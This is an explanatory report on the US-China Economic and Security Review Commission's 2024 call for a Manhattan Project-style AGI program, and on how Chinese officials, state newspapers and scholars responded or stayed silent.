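# China's response to the US-China Commission's 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

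## The commission's AGI recommendation and what became of it

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises the US Congress, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that equals or exceeds human ability across all cognitive domains. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

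The AGI proposal was one of 32 in the commission's report. Another was to end permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), the status that gives Chinese goods ordinary tariff rates without an annual review. A Chinese complaint about the report may therefore concern tariffs rather than AI.

### The commission

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security, and to report on this every year. The party leaders in the House and Senate choose its 12 members, none of whom sits in Congress. The commission holds hearings, publishes research and recommends laws. It cannot pass laws, fund programs or direct federal agencies, so its recommendations have effect only if Congress or the president takes them up.

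For its 2024 report, the commission held six public hearings, heard 59 expert witnesses, received classified and unclassified briefings, and sent members to Taiwan and Japan. All 12 members voted to approve the report, according to the opening letter of USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). They agreed on the ten most important of its 32 recommendations, and the AGI recommendation is listed first among them. Because the members voted on the report as a whole, their unanimity is weak evidence of how strongly any one of them felt about AGI.

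Reuters, in a story that the Indian news site ThePrint carried, described the commission as known for hawkish proposals. Chinese readers already knew the commission as a critic of China, so few would have taken its report for a neutral study.

### What the commission asked for

In one paragraph and two bullet points, the commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The recommendation does not name China, but the title of its chapter makes clear that China is the rival in this race. "Acquiring" could mean that the government would own or control the system, as it owned the bomb, or only that an American company would have built it. Further down, the commission gave the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which fits the second, looser reading.

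The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". MeriTalk, a government technology trade outlet, printed "usurp" where the commission's published text has "surpass". The two parts of the definition set different standards, and a program manager would need to know which one to meet. A system as good as a typical person at all mental work would meet the first. Only a system better than the best mathematician at mathematics and the best lawyer at law would meet the second, and many people in the field would call that superintelligence.

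The recommendation lists two specific actions. Under the first, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, and the money to fund them, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress normally appropriates money a year at a time, which doesn't suit data centers that take several years to build, or their lenders. Multiyear contracts let the government commit for longer. The commission expected private companies to do the work, as this clause shows, and did not propose a new government laboratory.

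For its second action, the commission wanted the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the federal government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. DO-rated orders go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and DX-rated orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon keeps the DX rating for a small number of programs, including ballistic missile submarines, because a top priority loses its value if every program has it. The commission did not list the AI items it had in mind. Chips, servers and power equipment would be the obvious candidates, and other buyers want these too.

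The recommendation omits several things one would expect in a plan of this size, including a dollar figure, a lead agency, a deadline, and any condition about safety or about who would control an AGI once it existed. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted the lack of a specific funding plan. The quantum technology recommendation in the same chapter is more detailed. It calls on a White House office to draw up a supply chain roadmap in consultation with other agencies.

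Press coverage nonetheless led with AGI. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created, which is more openly competitive than the commission's own wording.

### Why the commission wanted a race

The commission made its fullest argument in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the third chapter of its report. It argued that new technologies can create industries and change the character of warfare, and that the country that secures the lead "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and collect the economic benefits for decades. This applies most to technologies with first-mover advantages, which give lasting benefits to whoever arrives first. If AGI is one of these, coming second is worth little, and even a very expensive crash program could be worth its cost. The commission applied the balance-of-power argument to AI as a whole,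 but in the chapter's section on AI it did not explain why the first country to build AGI would keep its lead.

Jacob Helberg, one of two commissioners who explained some of the reasoning to the press, was also an adviser to the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and warned that the global balance of power could shift. He called energy infrastructure a serious bottleneck for training large models and suggested that a partnership between government and industry could, for example, speed up permits for data centers. At least part of the industry already favored more government support. A week earlier, OpenAI had asked for more government funding for AI in its own blueprint for American strategy.

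Michael Kuiken gave the other interview, which Axios published the following February in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He too based the case on being the first mover. The government would work through contracts with AI companies, and the commission had left the details to the executive branch. This explains some of the gaps in the text, and it means that Congress had an aim and two instruments to vote on but no design.

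The commission's evidence of China's intentions, in Chapter 3, is mostly about plans and money. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a Google program, beat China's top player at the board game Go, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. ChatGPT surprised the Chinese industry again in late 2022, and in 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. The commission placed these steps in a history of state technology drives going back to Project 596, the national effort that gave China its own atomic bomb in 1964.

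USCC cited an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that about 60 percent of all financing in China's science and technology system comes from government-related sources, counting tax incentives and off-budget money. State-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion, according to a March 2024 estimate, and a new national chip fund then raised another $47.5 billion. In October 2023 Chinese ministries set a target of raising the country's total computing power by half within two years. A Chinese official reported about $6.2 billion in government money and more than $28.4 billion from other sources, including private companies, for a project to build data centers in the energy-rich western provinces.

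The commission added military evidence but warned that it was old. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that 119 of almost 2,000 contracts the Chinese armed forces awarded between April and November 2020 appeared directly related to AI. Autonomous vehicles made up the largest group, at 38 percent, followed by intelligence and surveillance systems. The commission also reported that China joined the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but did not support an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

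The same chapter also describes Chinese weaknesses at length. The commission judged that the United States led in most of the building blocks of AI, including advanced chips, computing power and models. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind. Censorship rules risked holding Chinese models back, and many of the state's investment funds fell short of their goals. China was gaining fastest in AI talent. Its share of the world's top 2 percent of AI researchers, counted by where they work, rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent.

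All this evidence is about AI in general. The chapter's section on AI is more than 25 pages long and does not contain the term AGI.

### What followed in Washington

Congress does not appear to have created the program, and its closest legislative response was much smaller. A Senate bill would have required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to *S. 2604*, a summary on the unofficial tracking site Congress Docket. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, provided for a committee of this kind, called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Such a committee can prepare the armed forces for AGI, but it does not build AGI or have multiyear contracts to award to AI companies.

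President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, signed on November 24, 2025, resembles the commission's proposal more in its imagery than in its content. It compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Department of Energy leads the mission, a natural choice because it runs the national laboratories, several of which began as Manhattan Project sites. The order directs the department to join the laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train AI models for science on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show a first working version of the platform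 on at least one of them.

The Genesis Mission differs substantially from the program the commission proposed. The commission wanted the country to develop AGI, while the mission treats AI as a tool for physics, chemistry and biology. The commission also asked Congress for a statute with its own funding and for the highest defense priority. The president instead acted by executive order, which cannot appropriate money, and the order does not give AI equipment top priority in defense supply. It is hard to say whether the commission's proposal influenced the White House, because the Manhattan Project is a common comparison in American politics and officials could easily have thought of it themselves.

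The commission also turned to other priorities. It made 28 recommendations in November 2025, and the large technology program among them was for quantum technology, not AGI. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the program was meant to keep the United States ahead in the field. The reasoning resembled the case for the AGI program: whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption on which the digital economy depends. USCC's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) also proposed putting the offices that handle export controls and sanctions in a single agency, because China kept finding ways around both.

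The USCC research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary, but its argument is about industrial use of AI. It argues that Chinese companies release open models that take less computing power to deploy, and that factories using them generate industrial data nobody outside China has. Restricting China's access to training chips may therefore not prevent it from gaining an advantage through manufacturing. If this is right, being first to build the most capable model would matter less than the commission implied in 2024.

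By the summer of 2026, less than two years after the commission had made AGI its top recommendation, its main theme was data. Chen (2026), in *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage*, reported for Reuters on a new commission study of how China turns data into a national asset. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a retelling of the Reuters story by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that Kuiken, by then vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation.

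USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has one chapter on data and another on China's effort to control every layer of AI production "from Wafer to Weights". The report makes 30 recommendations, and the AI proposals described in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are largely defensive. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before Americans could use them in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales do not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Radio Free Asia's account lists no proposal for a program to build AGI.

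Relations between the commission and Beijing had meanwhile stayed cool. Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, the commission's first visit in seven years, and complained afterwards that many of the meetings he had sought never took place. Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology quoted by 观察者网, was not surprised. He said China sees the commission as a participant in policymaking rather than a neutral fact-finder, so letting the heads of leading technology companies speak frankly to its members is risky and offers China little in return.

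## What the Chinese government said

No Chinese ministry appears to have responded to the AGI recommendation. The Foreign Ministry's English transcripts for the days after the report's release contain no mention of the commission by reporters or spokespeople. The only known official Chinese reply to the 2024 report came from the Hong Kong government and concerned Hong Kong.

Foreign Ministry spokespeople used Cold War and zero-sum language around the time of the Commission's report, but about other things. Lin Jian spoke of the "Cold War era" eight days before the report came out, and Mao Ning of a "zero-sum mindset" eight days after. Rejecting the proposal in those terms would have been in character for Beijing, so people might assume that it did.

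### The briefings after the release

The commission released its report in Washington on the morning of November 19, 2024, with the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024). The Foreign Ministry's briefing in Beijing had already ended. The ministry posted the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 19, 2024* (2024), at 7:08 p.m. local time, or about 6 a.m. in Washington, so Lin's first chance to comment at a briefing came the next day.

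The commission does not come up in the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing transcripts for November 20, 22, 25, 26 or 27, either in reporters' questions or in the ministry's answers. On November 20, reporters asked about Russia's revised nuclear doctrine, Xi Jinping's state visit to Brazil and the trial of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai. Reuters, which had interviewed Jacob Helberg about the AGI proposal, asked about a military offensive in Pakistan. Much of the November 22 briefing concerned the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Mao Ning took the briefings the following week, when reporters' questions included new American export restrictions and Donald Trump's promise of an extra 10 percent tariff.

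The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) had its own reason to respond, since the commission wanted to end China's permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) status. But nobody raised the commission's report at the ministry's briefings on November 21 or a week later. The questions at the first briefing were about Asia-Pacific trade agreements (MOFCOM, 2024). At the second, the ministry answered questions on tariffs and expected American curbs on Chinese chip companies.

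This record lacks the Foreign Ministry's transcript for November 21, so there may have been an exchange about the report that day. The record is also almost entirely in English. *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference* (2024), a bilingual copy of the November 22 transcript, opens with the same announcements in both languages, but the Chinese versions of the transcripts may contain exchanges that the English ones lack. No statement about the report from the Chinese embassy in Washington has surfaced.

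An article in the state newspaper China Daily makes it less likely that the Chinese government officially rejected the plan in a statement that has since been lost. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published on November 28, described the AGI proposal and quoted two academics who criticized the commission, but no Chinese official. If the Foreign Ministry had denounced the plan during the previous nine days, a state newspaper running that headline would very probably have quoted it.

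The spokespeople mostly answer reporters' questions, so their silence partly reflects what interested journalists that week. But Chinese state media also ask questions. On November 27, the Xinhua news agency asked about a critical G7 statement, and Mao replied at length. A similar question about the AGI plan would have given the ministry an easy chance to respond. Perhaps officials saw little point in answering advice that Congress had not taken.

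### The reply from Hong Kong

The Hong Kong SAR Government, by contrast, responded within a day. In *Govt condemns US report* (2024), it said it "firmly rejected" what it called groundless attacks, slanders and smears. *HKSAR govt strongly disapproves of so-called US commission 'report'* (Wang, 2024) is the fullest account. A spokesman did not mention AI but defended the city's security laws, its reform of the district councils and the freedom of its universities. He condemned the threat of sanctions against judges and prosecutors as an attempt to intimidate them, and pointed out that the United States had run a trade surplus of about $270 billion with Hong Kong over ten years.

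The timing shows that Chinese officials had seen the report by November 20, the day of Lin's first briefing after its release. The subject is also typical. In 2023 the Foreign Ministry's office in Hong Kong joined the city's government in attacking the commission's annual report (Wu, 2023, *Commissioner's office, HKSAR govt slam US panel report*). It did so again in 2025 after the commission urged more sanctions on the city, as Chen and Ma reported in the South China Morning Post. So the ministry does sometimes answer the commission, and in both cases it was defending China's sovereignty over Hong Kong, which it treats as a purely internal affair.

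### Remarks that look like a reply

Several Foreign Ministry statements from those weeks could be mistaken for comments on the AGI plan if quoted without their dates or the questions that prompted them.

The statement most likely to mislead is in the ministry's transcript for November 11, 2024, eight days before the commission published its report. Bloomberg asked about a bill that House Republicans were preparing to remove China's permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) status. Lin Jian said that some American politicians wanted to "turn back the wheel of history" and return economic ties to the Cold War era. His answer was about tariffs, but it is easy to mistake for a response to the report because the commission also recommended ending PNTR. Yang Nan, a Chinese scholar whom Xu and Yang quoted on the report, repeated part of Lin's trade argument almost word for word, saying that ending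 PNTR would break World Trade Organization rules and only harm the two countries' common interests.

On November 27, Mao Ning urged governments to "discard the narrow zero-sum mindset", but she was responding to the G7's criticism of China over Russia, industrial overcapacity and Taiwan. Two days earlier, she had accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" in answer to a question about export controls.

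A month later, the ministry attacked a report on Hong Kong and Macao by a different body with a similar name, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams US report which smears 'One Country, Two Systems'* (2024), Mao said on December 23 that the commission has no credibility at all.

### The standard answer to an American report

The ministry's transcript for December 19, 2024 gives a good idea of how the ministry would have replied to the commission. The Pentagon had just published its yearly report on the Chinese military, and Agence France-Presse asked about the report's finding that corruption had damaged the armed forces' modernization.

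Lin said that the report was "filled with bias" and paid little attention to truth, but he did not mention corruption. He said the Pentagon was amplifying the "China threat" to justify American military supremacy. He described China as a force for peace that was equally determined to defend its sovereignty. He called on the United States to abandon "the Cold War mentality and hegemonic way of thinking" and help keep relations stable.

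The stock terms in such answers have fairly settled meanings. Cold War mentality means treating another country as an enemy bloc to be contained. At the same briefing, Lin said that a new Cold War could not be won and that containing China was "bound to fail". Zero-sum thinking is the assumption that one country's gain must be another's loss. The ministry applies the phrase to all kinds of rivalry, and Lin also used it that day to say that China made no such calculations in Latin America. Hegemony means one country's dominance over others and its efforts to keep it. In the Chinese account, a government that sees every Chinese gain as its own loss has a reason to contain China, and containment preserves that government's dominance.

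With its race and its Manhattan Project, the AGI recommendation would have been an easy target for all of this.

In March 2025 the ministry did have to respond to an American claim about Chinese AI. The US intelligence agencies had written in their annual threat assessment that China wanted to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. Feng Yaren and colleagues quoted the reply of the spokesperson Guo Jiakun in *中方批驳美国《年度威胁评估》* (2025), an article in the Chinese-language edition of Global Times. Guo said that to a man with a hammer, everything looks like a nail. He advised Washington not to see China through its own "hegemonic logic" (霸权逻辑), to drop outdated Cold War thinking, and to stop using strategic competition as a cover for containment. According to Zhou's English account, *China slams US report calling Beijing a top threat* (2025), the ministry complained of irresponsible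 and biased reports "year after year", as Lin had about the Pentagon in December.

None of Guo's remarks quoted in these accounts is about AI. His stock phrases could be used to dismiss almost any American report, so they reveal little about what Beijing thinks of a particular report's claims. Even if the missing transcript contains a rejection of the AGI recommendation, the rejection may well consist of little more than these phrases.

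### The official case against an AI race

Chinese officials gave more substantial answers when asked about AI itself. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that authoritarian governments were using AI to control their citizens and subsidizing cheap technology for export. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reported Guo's response that China was working hard to advance AI, took its safety seriously and wanted AI technologies to be open-sourced. He said China also opposed drawing lines by ideology, stretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and technology.

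The Chinese government used its sharpest language in July 2026, after senior American officials called for investigations of Chinese companies over "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused the United States of using technology and trade as political tools and of inventing grounds for sanctions. People's Daily's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Xinhua report on the statement, quotes the ministry as calling such threats "a typical form of AI hegemony".

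In none of these statements did an official set out the whole case against a race. Put together, they make an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Many countries can benefit from AI at once. Guo said that China had helped developing countries build up their capacity and wanted AI services to be more accessible. If one country downloads an open model, there is no less of it for the next.

2. Governments make the contest zero-sum when they treat a rival's progress as a threat and try to block it. The blocking also hurts bystanders. In November 2024 the Commerce Ministry warned that the expected chip controls would damage Chinese and American businesses and could severely affect the semiconductor industry worldwide.

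3. The security reasons that Washington gives are a pretext, and its real aim is to stay dominant. This is what the charge of AI hegemony means.

4. Governments should therefore manage AI together. Xi Jinping told the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro that countries should step up cooperation on governing AI, to make sure that it is "for good and for all". By coincidence, Lin quoted this line at his briefing on November 19, hours before the commission called for a race.

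Some of China's conduct fits the fourth step. China was among the 61 signatories of the Paris summit's declaration on open, inclusive and safe AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) noted in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*.

The first two steps are the most persuasive, at least for AI as most people use it. A farmer in Kenya who gets advice from a Chinese model takes nothing from anyone in Ohio, and export controls do impose costs on Chinese and American companies. The third is much harder to establish, because a government can want to stay ahead and also have real security worries. Even if the charge of hegemony is true, a given Chinese company may still have broken the rules. Beijing also has an interest in a rule against restricting access,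 since the country that trails in chips and computing power gains most from it.

The argument also largely doesn't address the commission's reasoning, which rested on first-mover advantage. If AGI gives such an advantage, it matters a great deal who builds it first, however widely today's models are shared. A Chinese official could reply that no such advantage exists, or that a race would make AGI more dangerous for everyone, but neither point appears in these statements.

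### What the official position leaves open

Chinese officials have tended to avoid saying whether China is trying to build AGI. In July, The Washington Times (2025) asked them about China's AGI efforts and about plans to combine humans and machines. The government said that it had introduced ethical guidelines and regulations for AI. The embassy in Washington added that China was building a governance system that balanced development and security. These replies about rules don't show whether China was pursuing AGI.

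Guo's reply to the threat assessment avoided a similar question. He could not easily have denied that China hoped to lead in AI by 2030, because the State Council's 2017 plan set much the same goal. But in the accounts of his briefing, he does not explain how China's ambition differs from the American one he was criticizing.

Xi's language at home is also harder to reconcile with the diplomatic position. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China needed to seize the opportunity in AI and "win the advantage" (赢得优势). Johnson (2025), who analyzed the speech for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, noted that it came months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Johnson inferred that Xi already had AGI ambitions from a speech he gave almost seven years earlier, though Xi did not use the term. Johnson also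 found that in 2025 Xi put as much weight on spreading AI through the economy as on breakthroughs at the frontier. Still, "win the advantage" implies a rival, and the phrase could easily have come from the commission.

Xi may see no contradiction. A country can try to excel at a technology without trying to stop others from having it, and Beijing mainly objects to attempts to stop others. But that defense applies only to the American restrictions, and the AGI recommendation was a plan to build AGI faster that restricted nobody in China. To object to the plan, Beijing would have to say what is wrong with one country trying to reach AGI first, and whether China would hold back if the United States did. In these statements, Chinese officials did not offer to limit China's own most advanced systems or suggest how another government could verify such limits.

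## How Chinese newspapers and scholars read the proposal

Chinese newspapers mostly treated the commission's 2024 report as a story about tariffs. Only two known Chinese articles discuss the AGI recommendation itself. China Daily published the first on November 28, and the only person who commented on the plan in it was an American. Global Times published the second on December 30. The newspaper accused the United States in the headline of wanting to stay dominant in technology, but the article's author also thought other countries could learn from the plan.

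Many Chinese writers have since argued that Washington wants hegemony in AI. They were writing about export controls, later reports and President Trump's programs, so their argument applies only indirectly to the AGI recommendation. Chinese-language outlets may have published more on the recommendation than has been found.

### The two newspapers

Both papers belong to the Communist Party. People's Daily, the party's official newspaper, publishes Global Times, a tabloid with Chinese and English editions that is known for its nationalist commentary. China Daily is an English-language paper under the party's Publicity Department, written mainly for foreigners. In 2020 the US State Department classed both as foreign missions, meaning it considered them controlled by the Chinese state.

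Party-owned newspapers are very unlikely to disagree openly with Beijing, but not every article they publish is an official statement. An unsigned editorial gives the paper's own position, while outside experts write more freely and officials can disown them. An opinion piece in Global Times is therefore good evidence of what its editors found acceptable, but weak evidence of what any ministry had decided.

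### The first coverage was about tariffs

Global Times published *Revoking China’s PNTR will harm US economy, global supply chain* (2024) just after midnight on November 21. In it, two Chinese trade experts discussed the proposal to end PNTR, item 18 on the commission's list. The article does not mention AGI. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade blamed "entrenched political bias and a Cold War mind-set" among certain American politicians, who he said were serving their own agendas.

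Li and Lin Jian were both talking about trade, but this story may be one source of the belief that Beijing rejected the AGI plan as Cold War thinking. It covers the Commission's 2024 report, contains the phrase "Cold War thinking", and ends with Lin's earlier remark about the Cold War era.

Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy under the Commerce Ministry, was calmer. He pointed out that the commission's report is a regular, non-binding advisory document. He expected companies to work around the politics and eventually influence policymakers. If officials also saw the AGI recommendation as non-binding advice, that would help explain why none of them responded to it.

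Chinese papers used Western research to argue against the tariff proposal. Global Times cited a warning from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, that ending PNTR would raise American inflation and hurt farming, mining and durable manufacturing most. China Daily cited an Oxford Economics estimate, made for the US-China Business Council, of up to 744,000 lost American jobs by 2025 and $1.6 trillion in lost output by 2028. The AGI plan was harder to attack with such estimates because it did not tax or block any trade.

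The editorial with the Oxford figures, China Daily's *Call to revoke PNTR status will derail Sino-US trade* (2024), criticized the commissioners. China Daily wrote that the commission had a "distinctly prejudicial makeup". It noted that the chair had worked for the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell and the vice chair for the Democratic speaker Nancy Pelosi, neither of whom it considered friendly to China. It also singled out Aaron Friedberg, who wrote *Getting China Wrong*, and Cliff Sims, who had pushed American intelligence agencies to focus on China. The editors complained that nobody on the commission would speak up against its bias.

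The unanimous vote for the report gives that complaint some support, though a commissioner's former job does not show that the case for ending PNTR is wrong. The editorial's choice of names also suggests that the editors were not thinking about AI. It omits Jacob Helberg, an obvious target because he had argued for the AGI race in the press while advising Palantir's chief executive.

Three days later, an American academic complained in Global Times' *Clamor for ending PNTR status reflects anti-China hysteria* (2024) that the commissioners had traveled to Taiwan and Japan for a report on China but apparently not to China. The academic is very probably Anthony Moretti, whose post, associate professor of communication at Robert Morris University in Pennsylvania, matches the author's. The criticism of the commission's evidence is fair, but Beijing may share the blame, since commissioners who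 visited China in 2026 could not get many of the meetings they wanted.

Moretti was also the American whom China Daily quoted on November 28. Xu and Yang's article reproduced the AGI recommendation and reported his view that Washington had come to treat almost all Chinese technology as a threat. "If you consider everything to be a threat", he said, there is "nowhere to go in terms of cooperation". He also disputed the idea that data is especially risky in Chinese hands, which is a separate subject from building AGI. He said the recommendation that "stands out" was the one on PNTR. The article quoted Yang Nan, who studies the United States at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, only on trade.

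### The Global Times article of December 30

The only known Chinese text devoted entirely to the AGI recommendation is *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024), which Global Times published in its economy section almost six weeks after the report came out. The newspaper identified the author only as an expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

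The author credits Reuters for the news of the proposal and may not have read the commission's own text. The article leaves out the two specific actions the commission asked for, multiyear contracts and top priority in defense supply. The author expects Washington to set up dedicated funds for basic research, applied research, industrialization and talent training, but the recommendation doesn't mention such funds. They sound more like Chinese industrial policy, which has relied on state investment funds for semiconductors since 2014.

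According to the author, the plan has two main aims. One is to "maintain the US' technological dominance on the global stage" by pooling resources and bringing together fields such as computer science and neuroscience. The other is to use AGI to raise productivity and boost related industries, including cloud computing. The author describes both aims neutrally, using "dominance" only once in the body of the article and otherwise preferring "leadership" and "competitive edge". The accusing words, "exposes" and "urge", appear only in the headline, which an editor may well have written. The article does not mention the Cold War, zero-sum thinking or hegemony. It also does not warn of an arms race or the dangers of AGI, which is surprising because the plan is modeled on the project that built the atomic bomb.

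In its last third, the article calls the plan's prospects unclear but finds "valuable insights" in it. The article says governments should make technological innovation a strategic priority, and describes the plan as "a call to action for other nations". It also says they should concentrate resources and plan for the long term, with steady investment and cooperation between the state and business. It attributes much of the original Manhattan Project's success to its ability to mobilize the best scientists, engineers and equipment, and concludes that a government facing a major technical challenge should coordinate people, materials and money in the same way.

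All of this was already Chinese policy. "Concentrate resources to do big things" is an old party slogan. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to make full use of China's "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制) for AI. The phrase means state-led mobilization of companies, laboratories and money behind a national goal. Lu and Cai (2025) quote the speech in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*.

The article is much more admiring than critical. The author criticizes the American wish to stay dominant but recommends the method, which is largely China's own and which the proposal seems to confirm. If the plan is a good example for other nations, it is hard to object to it on principle, and the only complaint left is that the United States would benefit from it. The intended reader is less clear, because an English-language newspaper would be an odd place to lobby Beijing for research money, though the author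 may have made the same case in Chinese elsewhere.

### The argument that Washington wants hegemony

The USCC's own argument about first-mover advantage is some of the best evidence for reading the proposal as a bid for hegemony. If AGI brings such an advantage, a plan to reach it first is also a plan to stay ahead of everyone else for decades, which is close to what Chinese officials mean by hegemony.

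Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue, of Tongji University in Shanghai, explain why the United States would want an AGI Manhattan Project now. They argue that staying ahead was enough while the country led by a full generation in AI. Then Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 came close in performance at a fraction of the computing cost, and a modest lead no longer felt safe. In their view, Washington's goal changed from "continuing to lead" to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距), in line with what they call its ambition for "unipolar hegemony" (单极霸权). They cite the American entity list, which restricts exports to named organizations and had grown to 3,163 entries by late September 2025. That month Washington also extended the restrictions to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company.

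In Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), Ding Gang, a senior editor at People's Daily, called talk of a Chinese AI threat mostly "a Cold War mentality", mixed with fear of losing technological leadership. He saw the same pattern in AI as in CoCom, a committee Western governments used during the Cold War to keep advanced technology from socialist countries, including China. He wrote that Americans fear the technology less than the stronger and more open China it stands for, which could challenge US hegemony.

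Global Times' *USCC’s Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025), a commentary published in November, attacked the commission's report for that year, which criticized Chinese overcapacity and warned that Beijing was turning supply chains into weapons. The newspaper attributed the criticism to a "deep-rooted hegemonic mindset" in which Washington calls any country a threat if it develops in its own way or will not defer to American rule-making. Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, called the report "a highly politicized document based on pre-set conclusions". The newspaper also complained that the commission repeats itself every year. That was unfair on AI, at least, because the commission had just moved on from AGI to quantum technology.

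Together these writings suggest an answer to the objection that a program to build AGI faster restricts nobody in China. The same 2024 report that proposed the program also asked for tighter technology controls, and chip restrictions were already in force. Seen this way, the program and the controls, which were plainly aimed at China, were two halves of one policy, because both widen the gap between the countries, the controls by slowing China down and the program by speeding the United States up.

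This is a serious argument, but it doesn't establish the motive, because a government that only feared coming second would also restrict its rival and speed up its own research. Ding takes American worries about military AI as a sign that America has aggressive intentions. By that reasoning, Xi's call to "win the advantage" in AI would be a sign that China has them too.

Lu and Cai count both tighter and looser chip controls as evidence for their theory, which makes it difficult to disprove. In July 2025 Washington again allowed some AI chip sales to China, in return for about 15 percent of the revenue. Lu and Cai treat this too as part of the strategy, arguing that the sales would take market share from Huawei. They also attribute a February 2024 tightening of "Buy American" rules to the Trump administration, although Joe Biden was president at the time.

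### The objection that a Manhattan Project would not work

Li Yan made a more practical case in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), an essay for the website China-US Focus. Li directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that foreign researchers link to the Ministry of State Security. The essay is about Trump's AI-for-science program, which Li regards as an effort to solidify American dominance. Li finds it reasonable to pool resources for such a program but objects to the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

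The wartime project was secret and had one clear goal, and its engineers needed a single breakthrough. Li writes that AI advances through constant improvement of data, algorithms and computing power, and is valuable because it spreads through many parts of society. Technology, talent and money also move across borders far more easily than in the 1940s, so no country can keep a monopoly. Li expects a "protracted war" rather than a sprint. The essay also lists difficulties in the United States: cuts to federal research funding, an aging power grid, and getting agencies, universities and technology companies to share data and intellectual property.

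Li's warning against steering AI research through one central platform does not apply well to the commission's proposal, which called for contracts with several companies and no central platform. Li's point about monopoly matters more, because the case for a race depends on a lasting reward for whoever finishes first. Even the original Manhattan Project gave the United States only a short monopoly, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. But Li does not show that AGI would spread as today's open models do. Companies chose to release those models, and a government that had just won a race to AGI could forbid such releases.

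Li and the December article both come from institutes close to the Chinese state, but they disagree about the most basic question the proposal raises. One presents the Manhattan Project as a model for big technical problems, while the other says its methods don't suit AI.

### Chinese calls for a comparable effort

Zhu Songchun, a prominent Chinese scientist, proposed something similar 20 months before the commission did. Zhu, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which was founded with state backing in 2020. According to CSET, a Georgetown research center, the institute openly aims at AGI. *AI proposals at Two Sessions AGI as Two Bombs One Satellite* reports that in March 2023 Zhu asked China's top political advisory body to raise AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state program that gave China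 nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. That program is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

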